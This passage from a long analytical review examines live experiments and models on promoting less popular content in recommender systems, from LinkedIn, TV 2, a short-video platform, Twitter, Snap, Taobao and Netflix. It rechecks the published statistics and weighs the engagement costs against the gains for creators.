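| First 50 | −0.278 | −0.338 to −0.217 | −0.13 |
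| First 75 | −0.247 | −0.309 to −0.185 | −0.10 |
| First 100 | −0.213 | −0.273 to −0.152 | −0.09 |

This measure always uses the skew of whichever gender is worse off, so chance alone pushes it well below zero. Part of the distance from −0.011 is noise, and errors in the gender labels add more. But noise should hurt men about as often as women, and in the detailed searches women fared worse. The average skew over the first 25 places was −0.144 for women and +0.040 for men. When the auditors shuffled the candidates at random, the two figures were −0.105 and −0.064. The rankings in the audit don't appear to come from the rule LinkedIn tested in 2018, which would have kept both genders close to their targets from the first page on.

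Behzad and colleagues suggest that LinkedIn still makes some correction, because the gap shrinks lower in the list. This is weak evidence because some searches returned only 111 to 160 candidates. The first 100 places then contain most of the pool, so their gender balance has to approach the pool's however the software ranks them.

None of this shows that LinkedIn misreported its 2018 results. The audit took place more than six years later, and LinkedIn may have changed its software by then. The auditors also used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper product that hides the details of candidates outside the user's extended network. They had to exclude those candidates, so a list that was balanced in full could look unbalanced to them. Their searches may also differ from those of real recruiters.

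The audit also did not measure engagement, because the researchers sent no messages and couldn't see anyone else's. But it limits how far an operator can extend LinkedIn's earlier finding that messaging held steady for three weeks under balanced rankings. The years since then would be further evidence that balancing does little harm to engagement only if the rankings had stayed balanced, and on the first page, at least, they may not have.

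## Experiments with mixed or negative results: TV 2 and a short-video platform

Between December 2022 and March 2023, the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 tested recommendations of less popular films on its streaming service. Clicks rose slightly in two of the three phases and fell by about 4% in the other. Also in December 2022, a short-video platform in Asia hid half of the videos by little-known creators from some viewers, and those viewers watched slightly more. Both results suggest that promoting less popular content can reduce engagement, but problems in the published figures make it hard to say by how much.

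### TV 2's three phases

TV 2 used calibrated popularity, which matches the mix of popular and little-known titles in a person's recommendations to the mix in their viewing history. Klimashevskaia and colleagues left half of the service's users with their ordinary recommendations and re-ranked the row of suggested films for the other half. Each group had more than 10,000 users, who were meant to stay in the same group throughout the experiment. The researchers measured the click-through rate for the whole row and expected it to fall.

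The first settings Klimashevskaia and colleagues tried had barely changed what people saw, partly because the team followed the convention of counting the top 20% of titles as very popular. They suspect the convention comes from how academics prepare data. Researchers often remove titles with few or no views, which makes popularity look more evenly spread than it is on a real service.

For the main test, they re-ranked only the first five films and tried three versions.

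| Phase | Change to the row | Clicks, ordinary | Clicks, changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: December 19 to January 19 | Top 5% of titles count as very popular | 24.87% | 25.18% | +1.25% |
| 2: January 19 to February 23 | Top 2.5% count as very popular | 18.91% | 18.12% | −4.18% |
| 3: March 1 to 29 | Little-known films picked at random | 22.59% | 23.10% | +2.25% |

Under the narrower definition in phase 2, a film in the top 4% no longer counted as very popular. This probably lowered the share of very popular films in people's histories more than on their lists, because recommenders favour the biggest hits. The re-ranker would then have had more to correct and replaced more of the hits. Klimashevskaia and colleagues don't report how many lists changed in each phase, so this explanation is a guess. It's also possible that after a month with re-ranked rows, users had already seen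 the little-known films that suited them best.

### Rechecking the significance tests

The researchers used one-sided tests and called the results of phases 1 and 2 marginally significant and that of phase 3 significant. A one-sided test is only valid if the researchers choose its direction beforehand. They seem to have chosen it after seeing the results, because the *p*-value of 0.05 for phase 2 comes from a test for a fall in clicks, while those for the other phases come from tests for a rise. Two-sided tests give *p*-values of about 0.12, 0.11 and 0.03 for phases 1, 2 and 3.

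The published statistics are also inconsistent. A *t*-statistic should equal the difference divided by its standard error. In phase 3, 0.51 points ÷ 0.23 points gives 2.2, which matches the printed value. The same calculation gives 2.2 for phase 1, where the paper prints 1.55, and 4.9 for phase 2, where it prints 1.59. The confidence interval therefore depends on which figure is right.

| Phase | 95% interval from the *t*-statistic | 95% interval from the standard error |
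|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3% to +2.8% | +0.1% to +2.3% |
| 2 | −9.3% to +1.0% | −5.8% to −2.5% |
| 3 | +0.3% to +4.3% | +0.3% to +4.3% |

The loss in phase 2 is real if the reported standard error is right, but if the *t*-statistic is right, the loss could be due to chance or could be as large as 9%. The sample size doesn't show which figure is right, because the paper reports only "more than 60,000" impressions and interactions per phase. If the number of impressions was close to 60,000, the standard error would be over 0.3 points in every phase, and the loss in phase 2 would be the only significant result.

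### Why random films also attracted clicks

In phase 3, the software picked the little-known films at random, regardless of predicted relevance. If clicks had fallen in phase 2 only because of lower relevance, they should have fallen further in phase 3, but they rose.

Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that people were curious about films they hadn't seen before, and that predicted relevance may be a poor guide to what viewers like. The measure may also have contributed to the result because it covered the whole row. A viewer who ignored a random film could still click on a familiar one beside it.

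Relevance matters much more when a whole list is chosen without regard to it. In a test at the German broadcaster ARD, Hauck and colleagues found that completely random lists had a click-through rate of 0.95%, compared with 3.60% to 3.87% for personalised ones, so TV 2's result doesn't show that an operator can ignore relevance. Clicks also don't show whether people enjoyed the film or stopped after two minutes, and four weeks may be too short for curiosity to wear off.

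### Fewer titles shown, more titles watched

TV 2 had hoped to promote more of its catalogue. But in every phase, the group with re-ranked rows saw fewer distinct titles in the row than the other group, although it watched more.

| Phase | Shown, ordinary | Shown, changed | Watched, ordinary | Watched, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,038 | 2,682 (−12%) | 2,545 | 2,884 (+13%) |
| 2 | 2,860 | 2,242 (−22%) | 2,540 | 2,954 (+16%) |
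| 3 | 2,625 | 2,542 (−3%) | 2,492 | 2,960 (+19%) |

The researchers attribute this to people with re-ranked rows finding something to watch sooner and scrolling less. That may be part of the explanation, but in phase 2 the group watched 712 more titles than the row had shown it. People must have found at least that many elsewhere on the service, and it isn't clear why re-ranking one row would cause that.

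The gap in titles shown was smallest when the software picked films at random. Calibration may have kept promoting the same few little-known films, which would help those films but few others. The paper doesn't report the average popularity of the films shown in the live test, so it doesn't establish how much the re-ranking reduced popularity bias. Even so, the University of Bergen's *PhD Candidate's Study on AI Bias Gains Wide Recognition* presents the test as a success in reducing the bias while maintaining engagement, and doesn't mention the fall in phase 2.

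### What the offline test had predicted

*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2022) compared three re-ranking methods on TV 2's logs before the live test. The logs held about 518,000 interactions between 9,408 users and 1,795 films. Precision is the share of recommended films that people had watched in the held-out data.

| Method | Precision | Average popularity | Share of catalogue recommended |
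|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 0.875 | 0.143 | 32.1% |
| Calibrated popularity | 0.837 | 0.130 | 39.2% |
| Personalised long-tail promotion | 0.818 | 0.100 | 34.3% |
| FA*IR (minimum exposure for little-known films) | 0.857 | 0.126 | 32.8% |

In the offline test, calibrated popularity lowered precision by 4.3% and increased the number of distinct films recommended by 22%. In phase 1 of the live test, both effects were reversed: clicks rose and the number of distinct films shown fell. In phase 2, clicks fell by nearly the same percentage as offline precision, but probably by coincidence, because the two tests defined "very popular" differently. Offline, the label covered the most-watched films that together accounted for 20% of all viewing, while in the live test it covered a fixed percentage of titles. A few hits can account for 20% of viewing, so an operator who copies a threshold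 from a paper should check whether it is a percentage of viewing or of titles.

Long-tail promotion cut average popularity by 30%, compared with 9% for calibrated popularity. The live test therefore used a fairly mild correction, and its results may not apply to stronger ones.

Other live evidence on calibration is scarce. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) reviewed 53 papers and found only one online experiment, TV 2's. Two live tests of other approaches found no significant change. In one, at an online shop, *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) corrected for the extra clicks items get from being high on a list. The average popularity of recommendations fell by 5.7%, and neither engagement nor financial results changed significantly.

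*What Drives Readership?* (Lacic, Fadljevic and colleagues, 2021) compared most-popular lists with four kinds of personalised list over two weeks at the Austrian newspaper DiePresse, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Anonymous readers' choices were less concentrated on popular articles at the end than at the start. However, a lockdown announcement and a terror attack in Vienna happened during that time, and the comparison over time had no control group.

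### Removing small creators' videos

The short-video experiment tested the opposite change. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, describes it in full, and the published conference version is *Traffic Allocation Optimization on Video Sharing Platforms* (2024). From December 2 to 12, 2022, the platform removed a random half of small creators' videos from the candidate pools of 4.5 million viewers and left the pools of another 9.1 million unchanged. Small creators were those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of all creators.

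Viewers with the reduced pools watched more. The platform rescaled its figures to keep them confidential, so only the percentages are meaningful:

difference = 24.9 ± 1.96 × 11.2 = 2.9 to 46.9

Dividing by the control group's average of 7,651.6 gives an increase of 0.33%, with a 95% interval from 0.04% to 0.61%.

Part of this increase may come from an earlier difference between the groups. In the week before the experiment, the treated viewers had already watched about 0.25% more than the others. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.10), but people who watch a lot one week tend to do so the next. If the whole gap persisted, removing the videos raised watch time by only about 0.08%. Hu and colleagues could have adjusted for each viewer's earlier watch time, which would have reduced this problem and narrowed the interval.

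They attribute the increase to quality. In a week of data on 188 million creators, viewers finished (watched at least 90% of) 15.7% of small creators' videos and 36.0% of other creators' videos. But completion also depends on a video's length and who sees it. A recommender has little data on a new creator's videos, so it may show them to people who aren't interested in them.

During the experiment, the completion rate was 40.27% with the reduced pools and 40.16% without them. If small creators' videos in the feed had a completion rate of 15.7% and the rest about 40%, moving only about one view in 220 from small creators to others would produce this 0.11-point rise. The small overall effect may therefore come from a large difference in completion rates that affected very few views.

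### Did active viewers lose out?

Hu and colleagues conclude that the removal harmed the most active viewers. CUHK Business School's *Small video content creators may be mightier than they look* repeats this as an established fact. The regression found that less active viewers watched 24.69 units more, and that the effect on active viewers was 86.05 units lower than that:

effect on active viewers = 24.69 − 86.05 = −61.4

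standard error = √(42.59² − 8.83²) = 41.7

The second line works because the variance of the difference between the groups is the sum of the variances of their separate effects. The difference between the groups is significant, but the loss among active viewers is not (*t* = −1.47). The confidence interval for that loss runs from −143 to +20, or about a 0.22% fall in watch time to a 0.03% rise. In the abstract of the 2024 version, Hu and colleagues say only that engagement rose, particularly among less active viewers.

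Even the standard error of 41.7 is probably too small. The paper calls its standard errors robust, meaning that they allow watch time to vary more in some groups than in others. But the printed values almost exactly match the ordinary formula, which assumes that watch time varies equally in both groups. Heavy viewers' totals almost certainly vary more, in which case the difference between the groups may not be significant either.

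Hu and colleagues argue that active viewers value variety and that small creators provide it. But active viewers with reduced pools watched only about 0.06 fewer video categories, out of about 34.

The evidence that small creators are more varied is also doubtful. The researchers scored each creator by adding up the squared share of each topic among their videos, so a lower score means more variety. Small creators averaged 0.10 and others 0.15. But someone who posts *n* videos, each on one topic, can't score below 1 ÷ *n*, so an average of 0.10 would normally require about ten videos per creator in a week. In the platform's other experiment, only 19% of small creators posted anything in two weeks. The average therefore probably counts creators who posted nothing as zero, which would make inactive creators look more varied.

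The researchers recommend showing more small creators to active viewers and fewer to everyone else. The results support the reduction better than the increase.

### Why promotion could cost more than removal gains

Promoting small creators would not necessarily reduce watch time by the same 0.33%. Suppose a feed includes a small creator's video that people watch for 19 seconds on average, and the next candidate is a star's video that they watch for 20 seconds. Replacing the first with the second gains one second. To promote small creators, the software would have to replace a video that people watch for 20 seconds with another small creator's video from further down the pool. If people watch that one for 12 seconds, the feed loses eight seconds.

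The result also depends on how the recommender was already treating small creators' videos. Removing videos can't raise *predicted* engagement, because the software could already have left them out. If actual watch time rose, the software was either overrating these videos or designed to show more of them than its predictions justified. Video platforms often do the latter to learn about new videos, so the experiment may have measured how much this existing promotion reduced watch time.

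Removing videos normally reduces viewing. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a random 10% of Snap's catalogue from each viewer in one group, and view time fell by 1.18% (±0.71 percentage points). When they hid 5%, it fell by 0.29%, with the same margin of error. If the increase Hu and colleagues found is real, it came from which videos the platform removed, since a smaller pool should not help by itself.

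Some experiments come closer to testing promotion. *The impact of recommender systems on content consumption and production* reports that watch time fell by 1.34% when another large video platform stopped recommending some of its most popular creators. In *Theory Instead of Experiment (TIE)*, Huang and Zhang (2025) ran 168 tests of different mixes of creators at Tencent and put the typical loss at 2.5% of clicks. But *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reports that the video app Kwai reserved 2% of what it showed for matching new videos to suitable viewers, without reducing daily users or watch time. The paper gives no figures for either measure, and because the share was so small, a substantial loss per video could have gone undetected.

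### A cost that most tests would miss

Watch time on the Asian platform varied widely, with a standard deviation about 2.5 times the average. By the usual rule of thumb, an experiment would need about 9 million viewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.33% change. With 320,000 in each group, as in Pinterest's skin tone test, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 1.2 percentage points, and the experiment would almost certainly find no significant change. The actual experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. Significant results from experiments with such low power tend to overstate the true effect.

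Very large platforms can measure effects more precisely. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that, in a test on 10% of Kuaishou's users, a method for reducing bias in recommendations changed watch time by +0.075%, with an interval from −0.06% to +0.20%. This interval rules out a loss of 0.33%.

A loss of 0.33% is small for a user but could matter to the company. For someone who spends 95 minutes a day on an app, it is about 19 seconds. For the company, it could cancel out the gains from two or three new algorithms, since *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) reports that a new algorithm on Kwai typically raises watch time by only 0.1% to 0.2%.

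## Effects on creators and on later recommendations

A test that measures only viewers' behavior can misjudge the total effect of promoting less popular creators. Creators who gain views may post more videos, and those who lose views may post fewer. The recommender is also trained on people's responses, so showing them different items this month changes what it predicts they will like next month.

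The first problem is smaller on Wikipedia, where the people who receive SuggestBot's lists also do the writing, so uptake already measures production. On a video app, an operator has to measure viewers' uptake and creators' output separately.

### What small creators did with more views

The short-video platform that removed small creators' videos from some feeds in December 2022 had run the opposite test earlier that year. From March 18 to April 1, it gave extra weight in its rankings to the videos of 480,048 small creators and did not change the weight for another 480,353. Hu and colleagues report that the boosted creators got about 266% more exposure than the others.

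Creators in the boosted group posted 5.87% more videos than those in the other group (95% interval 3.5% to 8.3%). They had already posted slightly more in the two weeks before the test. If that difference persisted, the boost raised posting by about 4.5%.

Either figure is a small response to a very large boost in exposure. If every doubling of exposure has the same effect, the 5.87% means about 3% more videos per doubling. Creators would then make only about 1% more videos in response to a one-third increase in exposure, the amount Pinterest gave pictures of people with darker skin.

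Like and comment rates on the videos did not change significantly, and Hu and colleagues conclude that quality did not decline. But these rates count only views above a minimum length, about 78% of the total, so they leave out everyone who immediately swiped past a boosted video. The paper also doesn't report how the boost affected viewers' watch time, so it measures the benefit to creators but not the corresponding loss to the audience.

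The boosted creators gained about 290% more followers than those in the comparison group, but this percentage is very uncertain. Creators in the comparison group gained an average of 3.9 followers each, with a margin of error of 4.4. Allowing for the noise in both groups, the data are consistent with any increase above about 70%. One creator received about 7% of all the new followers in the experiment.

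Roughly 1% of the sample were small creators whose videos had passed a certain number of views before the test. The platform also compared this group with the rest. The counts below are in the platform's rescaled units, and the percentages are estimated from the regression coefficients.

| Effect of the boost | Better-known small creators | Other small creators |
|---|---|---|
| Extra videos per creator | 1.17 | 0.16 |
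| Increase in videos | About 3% | About 6% |
| Extra followers per creator | 460 | 5.6 |

Hu and colleagues say that the boost did more for the better-known 1% of creators. These creators added more videos than the others did, but they already posted far more, so their percentage increase was only about half as large. The difference in followers was much clearer. About half of all the extra followers went to this 1%, and the gain for everyone else was not statistically significant. A boost for a whole group can therefore increase inequality within it.

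### Viewers who saw fewer stars

Many viewers also post videos, and what they watch may affect how much they post. *The impact of recommender systems on content consumption and production* describes a test that Tat Chan and three co-authors ran on a large video platform from January 8 to 15, 2021. The platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators to one group of users. The creators this group saw were about 26% less popular, measured by follower count.

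The researchers analysed 100,000 people who had both watched and posted videos in the previous month.

| Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | −1.34% | −1.8% to −0.9% |
| Videos posted | +2.71% | +1.4% to +4.0% |

The extra videos came from the viewers who saw fewer stars. The experiment didn't measure whether the creators who took the stars' places also posted more, so it tests a different effect from the boost to small creators. The viewers may have had more time to film because they watched less, or seeing lesser-known creators may have made them think they could find an audience too. The researchers could not separate the two explanations.

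Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a new video is worth. Suppose the average user watches an hour a day and posts one video every ten days. Over ten days, the change costs about 8 minutes of watching and adds 0.027 videos:

break-even value = 8 minutes ÷ 0.027 ≈ 5 hours of viewing per extra video

However, people who both watch and post supplied about 90% of the platform's videos but accounted for only 30% of its watch time. If everyone else also watched 1.34% less and posted no more than before, the break-even value would rise to more than 16 hours.

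The researchers also built a model of how people divide their time between watching and posting, using the platform's confidential figure for the value of a video. In the model, recommending creators at the 94th percentile of popularity, instead of the 99th, raises the combined value of watching and posting by 5%. Setting a different popularity level for each of four types of user raises it by 7%.

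These gains are predictions, and nobody tested either policy. Although the model was fitted to data from the experiment, it predicts a 1.89% fall in watch time and a 3.54% rise in videos, both larger than the measured effects. The paper's abstract says that the best strategy often involves less popular content, but in the version with four types, only a third of users would see much less popular creators, at the 71st percentile. For the rest, the best level is the 98th or 99th.

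### More attention on Twitter

In September 2021, Twitter boosted the posts of 1.6 million randomly chosen users for two weeks by multiplying their relevance scores by 16. Another 3.2 million users served as a comparison group. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, compared the time both groups spent on Twitter over the following two weeks. The boosted users spent 1.0% more time, or about six minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 1.3%.

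The boost raised the average number of likes, replies and retweets a user received from 269 to 724. But the median was 8 in both groups, so most of the extra attention went to a minority. The six minutes of additional use amount to 0.8 seconds for each of the 456 extra responses. A model that lets the effect differ between people estimates 8.4 seconds per response for the average user and more than two minutes for the most responsive 1%.

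Both averages can be right if people who received hundreds of extra likes cared little about each one. If each response had added 8.4 seconds, 456 responses would have added about an hour.

The most responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers, although they used Twitter less regularly than others. Mummalaneni and colleagues suggest that a platform could gain the most activity by directing attention to these users. Following that advice would often favour well-connected people, so a policy that increases creators' activity is not necessarily fair.

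### Why boosting everyone changes nothing

Mummalaneni and colleagues also point out that if Twitter had multiplied every post's score by 16, the order would have stayed the same. Boosting some creators' posts therefore helps them only by moving other creators' posts down.

Suppose ten creators share 100 views equally, and a test boosts five of them. Each boosted creator now gets 15 views and each of the others gets 5. The boosted creators get three times as many views as the comparison group, but this overstates their 50% gain because the boost also took views from that group. Economists call this interference. If the operator then boosts all ten, each gets 10 views again.

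Hu and colleagues did not adjust for interference because their experiment involved less than 1% of the platform's traffic. At that scale, the boosted creators probably took very few views from the comparison group, so the comparison is fairly reliable. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the platform boosted every small creator. They could all get 3.7 times as many views only if they started with less than 27% of the total, because their share can't exceed 100%. A fairness rule for one group can still raise that group's exposure, but each member may gain much less than in a small test.

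Researchers often divide both creators and viewers into separate markets so that a boost in one market can't take views from the other. Viewers in the treatment group see only creators in the treatment group, and likewise for the comparison group. The drawback is that each viewer has fewer creators to choose from.

Shen and colleagues measured this drawback at Snap by creating separate markets without changing the recommendation policy in any of them. Viewers in the reference group could see new and little-known content from 70% of creators. The table shows how much less other groups engaged with such content.

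| Outcome | 10% of creators available | 2% of creators available |
|---|---|---|
| Views | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| View time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Completed views | −19.0% | −41.8% |

The experiment restricted only new and little-known content. Viewers with access to 10% of creators spent slightly more time on established content, and the effect on the whole feed was about ten times smaller than the effect on the restricted content. But an operator testing a rule for little-known creators would be measuring the content that loses engagement.

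Shen and colleagues explain the loss by the fact that the best of many candidates is usually better than the best of a few. They model it as

loss = 1 − *p*^(1/α)

where *p* is the share of candidates that remains and α describes how rare exceptionally good matches are. A lower α means a larger loss. Going from 70% of creators to 10% leaves a seventh of the candidates, and the 12.3% fall in view time then gives an α of about 15.

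With that value, each market would need 47% of creators and viewers to keep the loss of view time below 5%, so one experiment would use nearly the whole platform. Keeping the loss of completed views below 5% would require about 62% in each market, which is impossible with two markets. The formula probably underestimates losses in small markets, since it predicts a 21% loss of view time with 2% of creators, but the measured loss was 30%.

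Both markets in an experiment lose about the same amount, so most of the loss cancels out when the operator compares them. In a small market, though, both the items that a fairness rule displaces and their replacements would be worse matches than usual, so the experiment could still overstate or understate how much the rule reduces engagement.

Snap's test also found that creators posted slightly less when they lost viewers. In the 10% market, view time on their new content fell by 32% and they posted 2.4% less. In the 2% market, view time fell by 46% and they posted 3.6% less. This works out at about 4% fewer posts for each halving of view time, close to the 3% increase for each doubling of exposure in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Both responses are weak, although the two platforms measured exposure differently. Some of the extra videos from boosted creators will therefore be offset by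 fewer from the creators they displace.

Operators can avoid shrinking the choice of content by testing a rule in communities whose members already interact mostly with each other. They can also switch the whole platform back and forth between two policies, but this suits quick responses better than slow ones, because a creator who decides to film more during a boosted week may post the new videos the following week, under the other policy.

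### What the recommender learns from a test

Recommenders use people's responses as training data, so a temporary change can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign to reduce nighttime use of a Chinese short-video app. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the app boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped boosting them for each user after showing that user one of them.

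The average user saw about 400 videos a day, so the boost altered at most one recommendation in 400. Only 18% of the treated group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Yet the treated group's total use rose by 2.18% during the campaign, and their use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75%. Total use remained 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six more weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

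The paper calculates standard errors for the campaign week as if each day were independent, even when eight of those days come from the same person, which makes the results look too precise. But even if each person's use were identical every day, the 95% interval for the increase in total use would run from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content for it to learn that they liked it, and that these users' responses to the campaign's reminders corrected this. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommended videos rose by about 4% and books' share fell by about 2%. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity content generally gained the most.

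The researchers inferred this learning from the recommendations and did not observe the software's internal estimates. Celebrity content's share rose only 0.6% after the campaign, which is odd if the software had mainly learned that people wanted more of it. People may also watch different things at 3 a.m., so more use at night could alone change the mix. The lasting increase in use is therefore much better established than the explanation for it.

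The campaign promoted celebrities, who are hardly underrepresented, so its results don't predict that a fairness rule would raise engagement. But the same kind of learning could change how large a bonus such a rule needs. Suppose the World Cup editor's software estimates a 1.0% chance that he will edit a given women's biography and a 1.6% chance for the men's biography it would replace. The women's biography needs a bonus of more than 0.6 percentage points to get on the list. If its true chance is 1.5%, the software will eventually learn this from his edits, and a bonus just above 0.1 points will be enough. If the true chance is only 0.5%, the bonus will have to grow to more than 1.1 points.

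SuggestBot had little opportunity to learn in this way. An editor who worked on a suggested biography of a woman could see related articles in later lists. But in the 2022 experiment, editors worked on only about one article added for gender for every five participants.

Learning also makes a test harder to interpret. If one model learns from all users, the comparison group's recommendations will change too, and the difference between the groups will shrink. Luo and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds. A test on 10% of users also gives the model far less new data than a full launch would. An operator could train a separate model on each group's responses, but each model would have less data.

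### A model of creators who leave

None of these experiments reported how many creators quit. Researchers have studied that question with models, whose results depend on the behaviour they assume.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes an imaginary platform with three creators and 210 viewers, where each viewer gets one recommendation. The table shows how relevant each creator is to each group of viewers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

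| Viewers | Mainstream creator | Niche creator | Low-quality creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Second group of 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Group of 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Creators tend to leave if they get less than 10% of the recommendations. In the paper, the chance of staying rises steeply around that point. The figures below use a simpler rule, in which creators always leave below 10% and otherwise stay.

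Ranking by relevance shows the niche creator only to the group of 10 viewers, so that creator gets 4.8% of recommendations. The niche creator therefore leaves, and those 10 viewers have to watch the mainstream creator.

| Policy | Total relevance | Relevance for the group of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only, before anyone leaves | 189.0 | 0.9 each |
| Relevance only, after two creators leave | 182.0 | 0.2 each |
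| At least 10% of recommendations for every creator | 164.6 | 0.9 each |
| Minimum in proportion to relevance | 183.2 | 0.9 each |

The equal minimum keeps everyone on the platform, but it requires the software to recommend the low-quality creator 21 times, which accounts for 18.9 of the 24.4 points lost. Keeping the niche creator accounts for only 5.5 points, because the software can show that creator to 11 people in the second group, who lose 0.5 points each.

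De Pasquale and colleagues propose setting each creator's minimum in proportion to their total relevance across all viewers, which is 59 for the niche creator and 1 for the low-quality one. A rule that gives the niche creator 21 recommendations then requires less than half of one for the low-quality creator. As with any merit benchmark, however, any bias in the relevance scores carries over into the minimums.

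Even the better rule raises the long-run total by less than 1%, from 182.0 to 183.2, and the benefit goes to the ten viewers who would have lost their favourite creator. The result also depends on the assumed threshold. If creators needed 12% of recommendations to stay, keeping the niche creator would bring the total to about 181, slightly less than if that creator left.

It isn't clear that real creators have such a threshold. In the experiments, posting changed by only a few per cent when exposure more than tripled or view time fell by nearly half. This response looks more gradual than the model assumes, though a few creators may have stopped posting entirely without changing the average much.

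### The order in which viewers meet creators

Creators can get equal exposure and still end up with very different numbers of followers. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) study this in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, using a model in which all viewers agree on who is best and follow a creator only if that creator is better than everyone they already follow.

Suppose Ana makes better videos than Ben, who makes better videos than Cam. Three viewers each see a different pair of these creators, so every creator appears twice.

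| Order shown to the three viewers | Ana's followers | Ben's followers | Cam's followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cam then Ben; Cam then Ana; Ben then Ana | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben then Cam; Ana then Cam; Ana then Ben | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Cam gains followers only by appearing first. If a platform recommends people in proportion to how many followers they have, this early luck can grow into a lasting advantage.

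The proposed solution divides viewers into equal groups, one for each ordered pair of creators, and shows each group its pair in the first two rounds. With three creators and one viewer per group, Ana would get four followers, Ben three and Cam two. Any other recommender can take over after the second round.

Jaoua and colleagues call an outcome fair to a creator if their rank by followers is at least as high as their rank by quality. In 20,000 simulations, every creator got a fair outcome at least 80% of the time with this method. Without it, the worst-off creator got one 57% of the time when the software recommended by popularity and 58% when it recommended at random. Viewers were about as satisfied with the method as without it.

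The method needs a great many viewers if their judgements are unreliable. For a 95% chance that the better creator in a single pair gets more followers, the paper gives 22 viewers per group as enough if they judge correctly 90% of the time, and 1,480 if they do so only 60% of the time. With 100 creators there are 9,900 ordered pairs, so the whole procedure would take about 218,000 viewers in the first case and nearly 15 million in the second.

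The assumption that viewers agree is also a poor fit for services that personalise recommendations because tastes differ. When the researchers applied the method to film-rating data, it helped less the stronger the existing differences in popularity were. A new platform could therefore gain more from it than an established one whose stars already have large followings.

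## Keeping the cost low

How much engagement a fairness rule loses depends mainly on the score gap between the items it removes and the ones it adds. An operator can often narrow that gap by finding better items to add or by choosing more carefully which users see them.

### Saving items that nearly made the list

A recommender may score hundreds of items for a visit and show only a few. Most systems discard the rest, including items that narrowly missed being shown. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps them, which runs on the short-video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app.

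After each session, the software saves up to 200 of the highest-scoring videos that the user didn't see. It collects these for 30 days and keeps the ones from categories that haven't appeared in the user's feed recently. On each new request, it adds up to 1,000 of them to the candidate pool, and the ordinary ranking determines whether any appear.

The researchers compared this with two alternatives in experiments that each lasted more than a week.

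| Videos added to the pool | New categories seen | Video views |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring, saved for 30 days | +3.47% | +0.36% |
| High-scoring, saved for one day | +0.55% | +0.02% |
| Random, from new categories | +0.12% | −0.17% |

Only the 3.47% increase is statistically significant. The 30-day version also raised the number of videos people watched to the end by a statistically significant 2.62%.

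Fan and colleagues' test of random videos found no measurable gain or loss, which is a weaker result than their conclusion that simply boosting unfamiliar content often backfires. People saw hardly any more new categories, so the ranking probably kept most of the random videos out of the feed. As with TV 2's first settings, the test therefore can't show how a larger change would affect engagement.

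The saved videos provide the better evidence. About 86% of the saved videos people saw were from new categories, compared with 6.2% across the platform, and people watched them past a set time about as often as they did the average video.

The predictions for unfamiliar content were also too high. The software predicted 15% more clicks than it got on videos from new categories, but only 4% more on other videos. The same system can make the opposite error, as in the World Cup editor's case, where the software underrates what he rarely comes across. Logs record clicks only on videos that the software showed, and it tends to show the ones it overrates, so the logs tend to miss the ones it underrates.

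That is also the main weakness of saving near misses, because if the software underrates women's biographies, few will score well enough to save. "New" on Taobao means new to that user, so a new category could be a very popular one. Fan and colleagues suggest using the method for underrepresented creators, but they haven't tested that use.

The method did almost nothing for the least active users, who had too few near misses. SuggestBot's editors, with fewer than five lists each in four months, might have the same problem. However, SuggestBot rejects hundreds of candidates for each one it accepts, some only because they need the wrong kind of work. If it left out a woman's biography because the list already had enough stubs, it could save the biography for the next list.

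### Better predictions for less popular items

Improving the predictions can also narrow the gap. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made. These were routine technical changes, none aimed at promoting less popular titles.

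| Outcome | Change with the improved recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |

Concentration here is the sum of the titles' squared shares, which falls as shares become more even. The most popular 5% of titles lost share, and nearly all of that share went to moderately popular titles. The least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained.

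Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the software recommends a hit whenever it can't tell what someone would like best. Suppose 60% of viewers would most enjoy a hit, 30% a moderately popular title and 10% an obscure one. An improvement raises the software's chance of recognising fans of moderately popular titles from 50% to 60%, and fans of obscure ones from 10% to 15%. Moderately popular titles then rise from 15% of recommendations to 18%, and obscure ones from 1% to 1.5%. Obscure titles gain little because they have few potential fans and the software has too little data to find them.

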